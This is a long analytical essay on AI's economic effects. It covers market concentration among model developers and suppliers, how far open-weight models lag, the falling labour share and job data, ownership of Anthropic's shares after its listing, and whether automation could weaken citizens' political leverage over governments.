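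The rows also use different kinds of data. The cloud figure uses 2025 revenue shares to approximate shares of computing capacity, and the chip figures are 2025 estimates by market trackers. The gallium figure counts China as one seller, regardless of how many Chinese companies refine the metal, so it measures how much supply a government could withhold rather than competition among companies.

### Where the figure for models comes from

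Akimitsu calculated the figure of about 1,150 for models from each developer's share of tokens on one marketplace, OpenRouter, on one day, 20 July 2026. The largest developer had 19 per cent, and no other reached 16 per cent.

OpenRouter handles only a small part of all AI traffic. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' report on companies' use of AI, *2026* (2026), puts AI agents' traffic on OpenRouter at 130.9 trillion tokens a week, or 80 per cent of the platform's total. At that rate, OpenRouter handles about 710 trillion tokens a month in total. Open models alone now process 2,900 trillion a month, about four times as much, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), a Chinese news article on the same report.

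OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of its traffic in July, whereas open models from all countries accounted for 19 per cent of American companies' usage in September. Customers who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models probably switch between models more than companies with direct contracts do, so the low index is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

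### Usage, spending and releases

Spending is a better guide to market power than tokens are, because it shows whom customers actually pay. Menlo Ventures' estimates draw on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. They cover what companies pay for API access, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Anthropic received 55 per cent of this spending, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent, so

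HHI = 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067.

A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 per cent, which give 2,770. Companies outside the top three could add at most 25 points to the new figure and 144 to the old one. The market went from the equivalent of 3.6 equal-sized sellers to 2.5.

Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses pay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined $122.7 billion a year (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its figures leave out people who pay for a chatbot themselves. As a rough check, Anthropic's accounts show third-quarter revenue running at $68 billion a year. Some of that comes from consumer subscriptions, but Anthropic could plausibly receive around half of the business total.

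The answer changes even more with the thing being counted.

| Measure | HHI | Equal-sized sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Companies' API spending, September 2026 | 4,067 | 2.5 |
| Models released by July 2026, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 |

Counting releases gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. The index by country is based on only 23 models and is consistent with a split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries. If one model had come from the second country instead of the first, the index would have been 5,198. Over the whole of 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models that Akimitsu counts, and American ones released 68. Dozens of companies can compete fiercely within two countries, so this index is more relevant to the power of governments than to prices.

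Tokens and spending differ because open models are so cheap. On average they cost $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models, according to 岳. If 19 per cent of tokens cost the lower price and 81 per cent the higher one, open models receive

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 per cent

of spending, which is the share Menlo Ventures reports. Their share of usage rose from 11 to 19 per cent in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. This is hard to square with Grogan's claim that open-weight models have turned AI into a commodity. Customers use the cheap models more, but they spend nearly all their money on the expensive ones.

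Measured concentration also depends on how broadly the market is defined. Companies spend $177 billion a year on using AI of all kinds, including applications, and the three big developers receive 69 per cent of it, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. If they divide that 69 per cent in the same proportions as API spending, the index is about 2,150, roughly half the figure for API access alone. But many application makers buy their models from the same three developers, and the broader measure misses some of that dependence.

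Ownership links could push the figure up again. Google owns part of Anthropic, but the HHI counts them as separate competitors. Counting them as one company would raise the index for API spending from 4,067 to 5,057. That would overstate concentration, since a minority owner does not control Anthropic's prices, but Google does lose less than an unconnected rival would when a customer leaves it for Claude. Amazon is in a similar position. Grogan reports that by February 2026 Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion, based on its own assumptions.

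### How close the leading developers are

The leading AI developers are closer in capability than in sales. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including these two, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

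Small differences on the index mean little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, at 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put GPT-6 Astra at 169, a three-point change that is larger than the two-point gap between the models.

The ranking of models also depends on the task. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had improved a lot.

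Anthropic receives nearly twice as much API spending as OpenAI, which may be partly because its models have been strong at coding. Coding is the largest use of AI applications, accounting for $34 billion of the $77 billion that companies spend on them each year. A developer can therefore take a large share of the market with a small lead in a field where companies spend heavily, and could lose that share if a rival caught up.

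### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. The lag is the number of days since a public closed model first scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 337, a level Fable 5.1 reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323 and is 177 days behind. Fable 5.2 has the highest score, at 368.

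Open models' lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better one. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Anyone comparing two estimates therefore has to know whether each one measures the lag on release day or an average over time.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has not narrowed by this measure.

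They had come much closer before that. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared successive generations on a scale where the best result of each era is 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

Open models lag further behind on harder or less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions nobody can download. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, or tune their models to do well on them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The lag of three or four months on the general indices may therefore understate how far behind open models are somewhat.

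Open models trail closed ones by a few months, and how much that matters to a customer depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla finds that either kind is good enough for jobs that would take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's. The same lag would matter more if progress sped up.

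### Prices for the same capability

If rivals are this close, customers should be able to get the best performance of a few months ago for much less. The average price of open models fell from $0.45 to $0.13 per million tokens in a year, while use rose 22.5-fold, according to 财联社. But the average can fall without any price cuts if customers switch to cheaper models. Suppose half of all tokens cost $0.80 per million and half cost $0.10, for an average of $0.45. If the cheaper tokens' share rose to 95 per cent, the average would fall to $0.135. However, open models also improved during the year, which the average price does not reflect.

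Mozilla's comparison from September 2026 comes closer to holding capability fixed. The best open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 30 per cent as much. It scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60 per cent as much. The leading closed model therefore scored one point higher than Fable 5 at half the price, which fits Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been out for less than three months.

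A price that halves in three months could reflect lower costs as well as competition. Even a monopolist passes on part of a saving. With the demand curve used earlier, P = 100 − Q, a monopolist whose cost per unit fell from 10 to zero would cut its price from 55 to 50. The open model at 30 per cent of the price is stronger evidence of competition, because a customer who finds Fable 5 too expensive can buy a model nearly as good from another supplier.

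### What an HHI can and cannot show

In Cournot's model, the HHI translates directly into a profit margin:

average margin = (HHI / 10,000) / ε,

where the margin is the part of the price above marginal cost, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. In the earlier example with three equal firms, the HHI is 3,333 and ε is 0.48, so the margin is 69 per cent. If customers were more sensitive to price and ε were 2, the same index would give a margin of 17 per cent. In Bertrand's price war, two equal firms have an HHI of 5,000 and no margin at all. Without knowing how the firms compete and how customers respond, nobody can read market power from the index.

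American companies' spending on open-weight models is highly concentrated, even though these are the cheapest models on the market. Kimi receives 61 per cent of it, DeepSeek 15 per cent, GLM 11 per cent, Llama 7 per cent and Qwen 3 per cent, according to 岳. These shares give an HHI of 4,125, slightly higher than the figure for API spending as a whole. Other companies can host Kimi, so its developer, Moonshot, has little power to raise the price, and some of the money spent on Kimi presumably goes to other hosts.

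A rising index can also mean that customers have found a better product. Anthropic may have gained 15 percentage points in a year because its coding models were better. That would be healthy competition so far, though Anthropic could later use its position to raise prices.

A low concentration index also gives little reassurance when customers have very different needs. Ten developers with equal market shares give an index of 1,000, but if only two of them can do the hardest work reliably, customers who need that work face an index of 5,000. Akimitsu cites work by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors, who found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. For AI, the difficulty is in drawing market boundaries between tasks, and there is almost no data on market shares by task.

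### Bottlenecks upstream

Having many model makers does little to prevent concentration if they all need the same supplier. Suppose four developers have equal market shares, which gives an HHI of 2,500. If the only company that can package their chips gives one developer 70 per cent of its capacity and the others 10 per cent each, and sales are proportional to chip supply, the HHI rises to 5,200 even if the models stay the same.

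A supplier would not normally want one AI developer to dominate, because that developer could bargain down its prices. Nvidia gains from having many developers bid for its chips, as its profits suggest. A dominant supplier may therefore help keep several developers in business while taking much of what they earn. The risk of one developer dominating is greater when the supplier also sells AI models, as Google does, or when a government controls the supply.

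Governments matter most at the minerals stage of the supply chain. Akimitsu, measuring reserves on the same scale, shows that the concentration there comes more from refining than from geology. China holds 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of its graphite, and it holds 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of its cobalt. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield about five times current gallium production if companies installed recovery equipment.

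Other countries could break these bottlenecks, but slowly. A new mine can take more than a decade from discovery to first production, and a company that builds a refinery risks a price war with the Chinese incumbents. Electricity is also a bottleneck, although no company has a monopoly on it. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, a delay the HHI doesn't capture because it measures only market concentration.

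First place on Epoch AI's model index, by contrast, changed hands within weeks in the autumn of 2026. A company or government seeking lasting control over the AI industry would probably gain more from a scarce input than from the leading model. That is a good reason to watch chips, packaging and power at least as closely as the number of developers.

### No monopoly so far

No AI developer had a monopoly in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index, Google was improving, and customers who could accept performance three or four months behind the best models could run an open-weight model. Yet the two largest developers' share of API spending rose from 67 to 86 per cent in a year. For the customers in that spending data, the market already looks more like a duopoly than like OpenRouter, where many developers compete.

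These measurements also cover only what developers sell or publish. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than public tests show, and its lead would not appear in its sales until it released something based on that research.

Test scores also can't show who will pay for the next open model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the long-run future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It also suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

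Extending present trends is risky, whether they favour open or closed models. On Mozilla's estimates, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if nothing changed. Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the shrinking gap on an index of general capability to forecast the day on which open models would draw level. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. A straight-line projection of Anthropic's share of API spending, which would reach 100 per cent in September 2029, is no more reliable.

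## Evidence on wages, capital income and share ownership

Trammell and Patel's forecast of concentrated wealth depends on whether AI lets capital replace labour throughout production, not on how many companies sell AI. Such replacement would raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. Economists have estimated this elasticity thousands of times, and the two largest reviews of these estimates both put it below 1.

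### Estimates from before AI

*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and most estimates for single industries were similar. The estimates differed mainly because researchers made different assumptions about technology. A firm that uses more machines per worker than it did ten years ago may be responding to higher wages or to improvements in the machines.

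Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019), in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and arrived at an even lower figure of 0.3. The uncorrected average was 0.9, but they adjusted for publication bias (journals' preference for some results over others), the use of aggregated data, and studies that left out how firms' use of capital responds to its cost.

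Under the production formula given earlier, if capital owners start with 30 per cent of income and capital per worker doubles, their share falls to 28 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87, to 16 per cent with 0.45 and to 8 per cent with 0.3.

The history of invention suggests the same. If a country had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent more efficient. Yet inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which Trammell and Patel take as a sign that labour is the bottleneck. Piketty's evidence for an elasticity above 1 came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both had unusually little capital relative to output and capital's share dipped instead of rising. Trammell and Patel reply that heavy regulation of capital could explain the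 dip. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, accounted properly for depreciation and prices, and found that the capital stock and capital's share moved in opposite directions.

### Why past estimates may not hold

An elasticity describes the technology in use when it was measured. Suppose a warehouse has ten forklifts and ten drivers. An eleventh forklift is useless without another driver, so the measured elasticity is zero. If the forklifts become self-driving, the eleventh is worth as much as the first, but data on the old forklifts would not have predicted this. The reviewed studies all come from an economy in which, as Trammell said in Patel's interview, nothing had been completely automated, because people still did much of the work of building the machines.

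The first economy-wide estimate for AI itself is also below 1. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) treat AI hardware as a separate kind of capital. After adjusting for quality, they find that its price fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024, and that the stock of AI hardware in the United States grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI and a bundle of high-skilled workers and their equipment, so the two are gross complements.

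This is weak evidence about full automation. The data on AI capital end in 2024, when AI agents could do far less on their own than now, and AI's weight in production was only about 2.4 per cent. The estimate also treats skilled workers and their equipment as one input, so it cannot show whether AI is replacing those workers.

### The labour share in 2026

Workers' share of American income is falling, as it would be if AI were already replacing labour on a large scale. In businesses outside farming, the labour share was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous low was a quarter earlier, as reported in the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A broader measure from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits as a share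 of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half on that measure, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 per cent and real hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent. That gap of 1.7 percentage points lowers a labour share of about 53 per cent by roughly 0.9 points. Over the same year, non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7 per cent.

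The decline began long before generative AI, however. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by New York Fed economists, puts the share at around 63 per cent for much of the late twentieth century, with a sustained fall from the early 2000s. By June 2026 the share was only 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, having followed much the same path as after earlier recessions. The fall came almost entirely from within industries, rather than from output moving to industries that employ fewer people. That breakdown uses fourteen broad sectors and ends in 2024, so it would probably miss an effect of AI on a few occupations in 2026.

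### What counts as labour income

Part of the long decline in the labour share comes from how people report their income. Suppose a surgeon who owns a clinic takes $500,000 a year as salary, then reorganises the business for tax reasons and takes $200,000 as salary and $300,000 as profit. Measured labour income falls by $300,000, even though the surgeon does the same work. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* attributes a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to such shifts.

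Statisticians' treatment of software and research matters even more. Suppose a firm has output of 1,000 and pays 600 in wages, including 100 to programmers who write software for its own use. The labour share is 60 per cent. If statisticians count the software as an investment worth 100, output rises to 1,100, the extra 100 counts as capital income, and the labour share falls to 54.5 per cent. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2018) finds that counting software and research as investment explains the whole decline in the labour share up to that time, "in a purely accounting sense". Imas made a similar point in Patel's interview, apparently referring to *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share* (Atkeson, 2020). But a company's software belongs to its shareholders, so a measure of who owns the economy should probably count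 it as capital.

Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, objects that income that does not go to workers does not necessarily go to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew 68 per cent, taxes on production and imports 87 per cent, and rental income, which includes the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves, 92 per cent. Dividends and interest grew only 52 per cent, even though after-tax profits grew 113 per cent, because companies kept much more of what they earned. Long considers these retained profits good for investment, which may be true, but they still belong to shareholders and make their shares more valuable.

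Taxes are a better reason for caution about the latest figures. The data firm Haver Analytics excludes taxes from total income and finds that labour's share of private business income fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022. It concludes that the further fall many people expect from AI had not happened by early 2026.

One error works in the opposite direction, making the official labour share too high. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, Epoch AI estimates that official figures miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States and have understated GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. If the missing income equals 0.3 per cent of total income and is all profit, the true labour share is only about 0.15 percentage points below the official one.

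econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, accepts the correction for taxes and still considers the decline real. Before 2000, low unemployment usually helped workers win a larger share, and recently it has not. That points to a loss of bargaining power, which could have many causes besides AI.

### Missing white-collar jobs

Employment data might show the effect of AI sooner, because companies can stop hiring long before national income changes noticeably. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI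 as a possible cause.

The other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that the old trend predicted but that never happened, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that trend would have continued. Higher interest rates may also have slowed hiring, and the decline began in 2023, when few companies used AI for much. Many companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. In an interview reported by Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, the economist Ilian Mihov calls AI an excuse for the resulting cuts.

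Research on individual workers and firms is divided. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite one study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to others, and another in which firms that adopted AI employed more people, even in jobs that AI seemed likely to replace. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, describes the effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed.

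Even if AI caused the whole employment gap, it would explain little of the labour share's long decline. If the 1.5 million missing jobs had each paid $100,000 a year, the lost pay would be $150 billion, or about half a per cent of national income. The true loss is smaller because some of the people affected have found other work.

### Call centres

Call centres are a clearer case because chatbots do the same work of answering routine questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

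Offshoring could explain the losses in rich countries. Contact centres and similar businesses in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures in the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). But offshoring moves jobs between countries, so it should not reduce the world total much. Self-service apps and websites could reduce it, as could weaker demand after the pandemic boom in online shopping. AI is probably part of the explanation, but the timing alone cannot show how large a part.

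In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Imas told Patel that American telephone operators also mostly moved to lower-paid jobs, and that companies took from 1920 to 1940 to replace them, although the technology already existed. If AI has the same effect, labour's share could fall for years without a rise in unemployment that would alarm voters. Imas also pointed out that the employment rate among Americans of prime working age was higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000.

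### Output, productivity and the stock market

AI has so far raised American output mainly through spending. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Including the boom in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more, brings the gain to about 0.6 per cent. These figures exclude any productivity gains from using AI. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". In *What If?*, Furman also warns that the model tends to produce small responses and may understate some effects.

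Feng reports that in July Furman guessed AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, or about 17 per cent in total, so by this guess AI accounts for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. Carollo and colleagues also find small effects, and think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

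The third quarter of 2026 looks more promising, with output per hour growing at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. But the first estimate was 3.6 per cent, and a single quarter can mislead. Companies can also raise output per hour for a while by working their staff and equipment harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that adjusts for this effect and for the amount of equipment. That measure grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, when output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 per cent.

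Furman thinks the stock market boom has mattered more to the economy so far than the data centres have. The AI boom may therefore have affected inequality more through share prices than through wages.

### Who holds the shares

In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. In 2023, the richest 1 per cent of households held 54 per cent of publicly traded shares and the poorer half held 1 per cent. The country has about 130 million households, so a $1 trillion rise in the value of their shares would bring an average gain of about $400,000 to each household in the top 1 per cent and about $150 to each one in the poorer half.

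The companies that grow fastest are often still private. Trammell and Patel put the private part of American corporate capital at 8 per cent in 2000 and 19 per cent now. Their figures come from official data on closely held shares in non-financial companies, which cover family businesses as well as AI start-ups. Starting in 2000 also exaggerates the trend somewhat, because the dot-com boom had pushed public share prices unusually high that year. The trend may reverse, since SpaceX and Anthropic both went public with record-breaking share sales (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

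### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares in its November offering for small investors. The offering raised $93.5 billion, so small investors could buy at most $18.7 billion of shares, or about 1.2 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) gives the stakes of the two largest known holders, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

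| Holder | Share of Anthropic | Value at the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | nearly 15% | about $220 billion |
| Google | about 14% | about $210 billion |
| Small investors in the offering | at most 1.2% | at most $19 billion |
| Other buyers in the offering | at least 5% | at least $75 billion |
| Founders, staff and everyone else | about 65% | about $970 billion |

Most of the rise in value came before the listing. Anthropic's investors had put in about $259 billion by the end of November, including the money from the listing. The remaining $1.2 trillion or so of its value was a gain for people and companies that already held shares. Small investors who bought shares at $83 and held them until 4 December gained about 11 per cent, or at most $2 billion between them. Anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 18 per cent by then.

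Small investors with shares in Amazon or Google's parent company already owned a little of Anthropic indirectly. But ownership of those shares is presumably about as concentrated as share ownership in general. If it matches the 2023 figures, the poorer half of American households indirectly held about $4 billion of the two companies' combined $430 billion stake. Index funds will now spread Anthropic's shares more widely, but people who save through them pay the market price, so they benefit only from any later gains.

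Anthropic's founders and staff have become extremely rich, at least on paper. A 1 per cent stake was worth $15 billion at the offer price. Staff could sell only 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the company's share price.

Some of this wealth may go to charity. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. A founder with $15 billion who kept this promise would still have $3 billion. The pledges could do a lot of good, but they would not necessarily spread ownership. If the shares go to foundations, a small number of trustees will decide when to sell them and what to do with the money.

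### How to recognise self-replicating capital

A falling labour share and a few enormous fortunes could also come from market power, tax rules or a stock market bubble. The regime that Trammell and Patel describe has a more specific feature, which is that machines can build more machines with hardly any human work. Trammell and colleagues at Stanford track it with what they call the network-adjusted capital share, the part of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. For product i it is

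nᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼnⱼ,

where cᵢ is the part that goes directly to the producer's owners, aᵢⱼ is the part that it spends on inputs from industry j, and nⱼ is the same measure for that industry.

Suppose a robot maker receives $100, of which $30 goes to its owners, $30 to its workers and $40 to suppliers that divide their revenue in the same proportions. If n is the share of revenue that ends up with owners, including the owners of suppliers, then n = 0.3 + 0.4n, so n is 50 per cent. If the robot maker replaces all its workers and its owners keep the $30 those workers were paid, but its suppliers change nothing, n rises only to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent when the suppliers, and their suppliers, have replaced their workers too.

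Trammell told Patel that the figure for American computers and electronics has been very stable at around 50 per cent. In July 2026, *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page where Trammell and colleagues publish their results, described it as flat or slightly falling. The highest figure for any industry was below the peak it reached earlier in the century.

The page compares each of twelve indicators with the range of values that would be likely if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and a reading from the 80th percentile up to the 95th counts as mild evidence.

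| Reading in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity; both network-adjusted capital shares; energy consumption |

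The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Two readings count as strong because the test compares them with 2010. Both continue trends that began long before generative AI, so they do not show that AI caused the increase.

The network-adjusted share also has a weakness, because it counts monopoly profit as capital income. If chip companies raised their prices while employing as many people as before, the figure for electronics would rise without any automation. Researchers would also have to check that the hours of human work behind each machine were falling throughout the supply chain, including in Taiwan and other countries that make most of the advanced parts.

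Growth rates help to distinguish automation from market power as the cause of a falling labour share. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate as well as lower the labour share. Market power can also lower the labour share, but it gives no reason to expect faster growth. Returns on capital help too, since self-replicating machines would keep earning a high return as they multiplied. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* uses government supply-chain data to calculate how fast such machines could reproduce, which gives a benchmark for the expected growth rate.

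A network-adjusted share close to 100 per cent in electronics, together with faster growth and high returns on a rapidly growing stock of machines, would be strong evidence that the regime had begun. Even then, labour's overall share might not be heading for zero, as Trammell acknowledged to Patel, because people might spend most of their extra income on human services. Suppose machine-made goods required no labour but made up only 40 per cent of spending, and workers received 90 per cent of spending on everything else. Labour would then receive 54 per cent of income, slightly more than the share American businesses pay their workers now.

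## Whether governments can and will keep managing the market

A managed market needs a government that can tax the owners of capital and has a reason to do so. For two centuries, one reason has been that governments depended on the people who worked, paid taxes and served in the army. If labour's share of income falls far enough, governments may lose this reason when taxing capital matters most.

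### Why the rich let the poor vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution, even though they could expect poor voters to raise taxes. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, about as high as South Africa's modern record, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927.

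According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the elite extended the vote instead of just handing out money because nobody would have trusted it to keep paying. In their model, the poor can seize the country's capital, but the fighting destroys part of it, and the poor are organised well enough to try only in some periods. Once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to continue the payments. The vote is harder to take back, so extending it commits the elite to redistribution later.

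Suppose 80 per cent of people have an income of 50 and the rest have 300, for an average of 100. Taxes cannot exceed 40 per cent, because above that rate everyone would move into untaxed production at home. A democracy taxes at 40 per cent and pays everyone 40, which leaves a poor person with 70. A revolution destroys half the capital and leaves each poor person with 62.5 from then on. The poor therefore prefer democracy to revolution, and revolution to staying at 50.

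If the elite offers the same payments without the vote, the poor get 70 in periods when they can threaten the elite and 50 in the others. If the poor value income in the next period 90 per cent as much as income now, this offer prevents a revolution only when they can threaten the elite in at least 58 per cent of periods. If they can do so less often, the elite has to share power. A frequent threat can thus bring welfare payments instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, created a welfare state.

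They accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped to spread democracy, especially in the case of votes for women. The pessimistic argument about AI therefore requires only that fear of revolution was a major cause of that spread.

### What automation would remove

If an automated army made revolution hopeless in the example, the elite would have no reason to offer the poor payments or votes. Trammell and Patel cite Garfinkel's 2021 argument that the masses will lose their political power once AI takes away their economic power. Workers could not stop production by striking, and a government could fight without persuading anyone to enlist.

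The model's implications are less clear for countries that are already democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away, although they acknowledge that coups happen. They justify this by arguing that it is hard to exclude people who have already formed political parties. Automation might make excluding them easier.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes three ways in which states depend on their citizens. Governments need tax revenue, so they benefit from a healthy and educated workforce. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. They also need judges and officials, who use discretion in applying the law. AI could replace people in all three roles. Elections could continue as before, but a government that ignored its citizens would lose much less.

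Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil or minerals rather than taxes on work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays, Drago and Laine argue that AI would give every government the same incentives, because schools and hospitals would no longer raise revenue by making workers more productive. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards the oil states' levels as a sign that the curse had begun.

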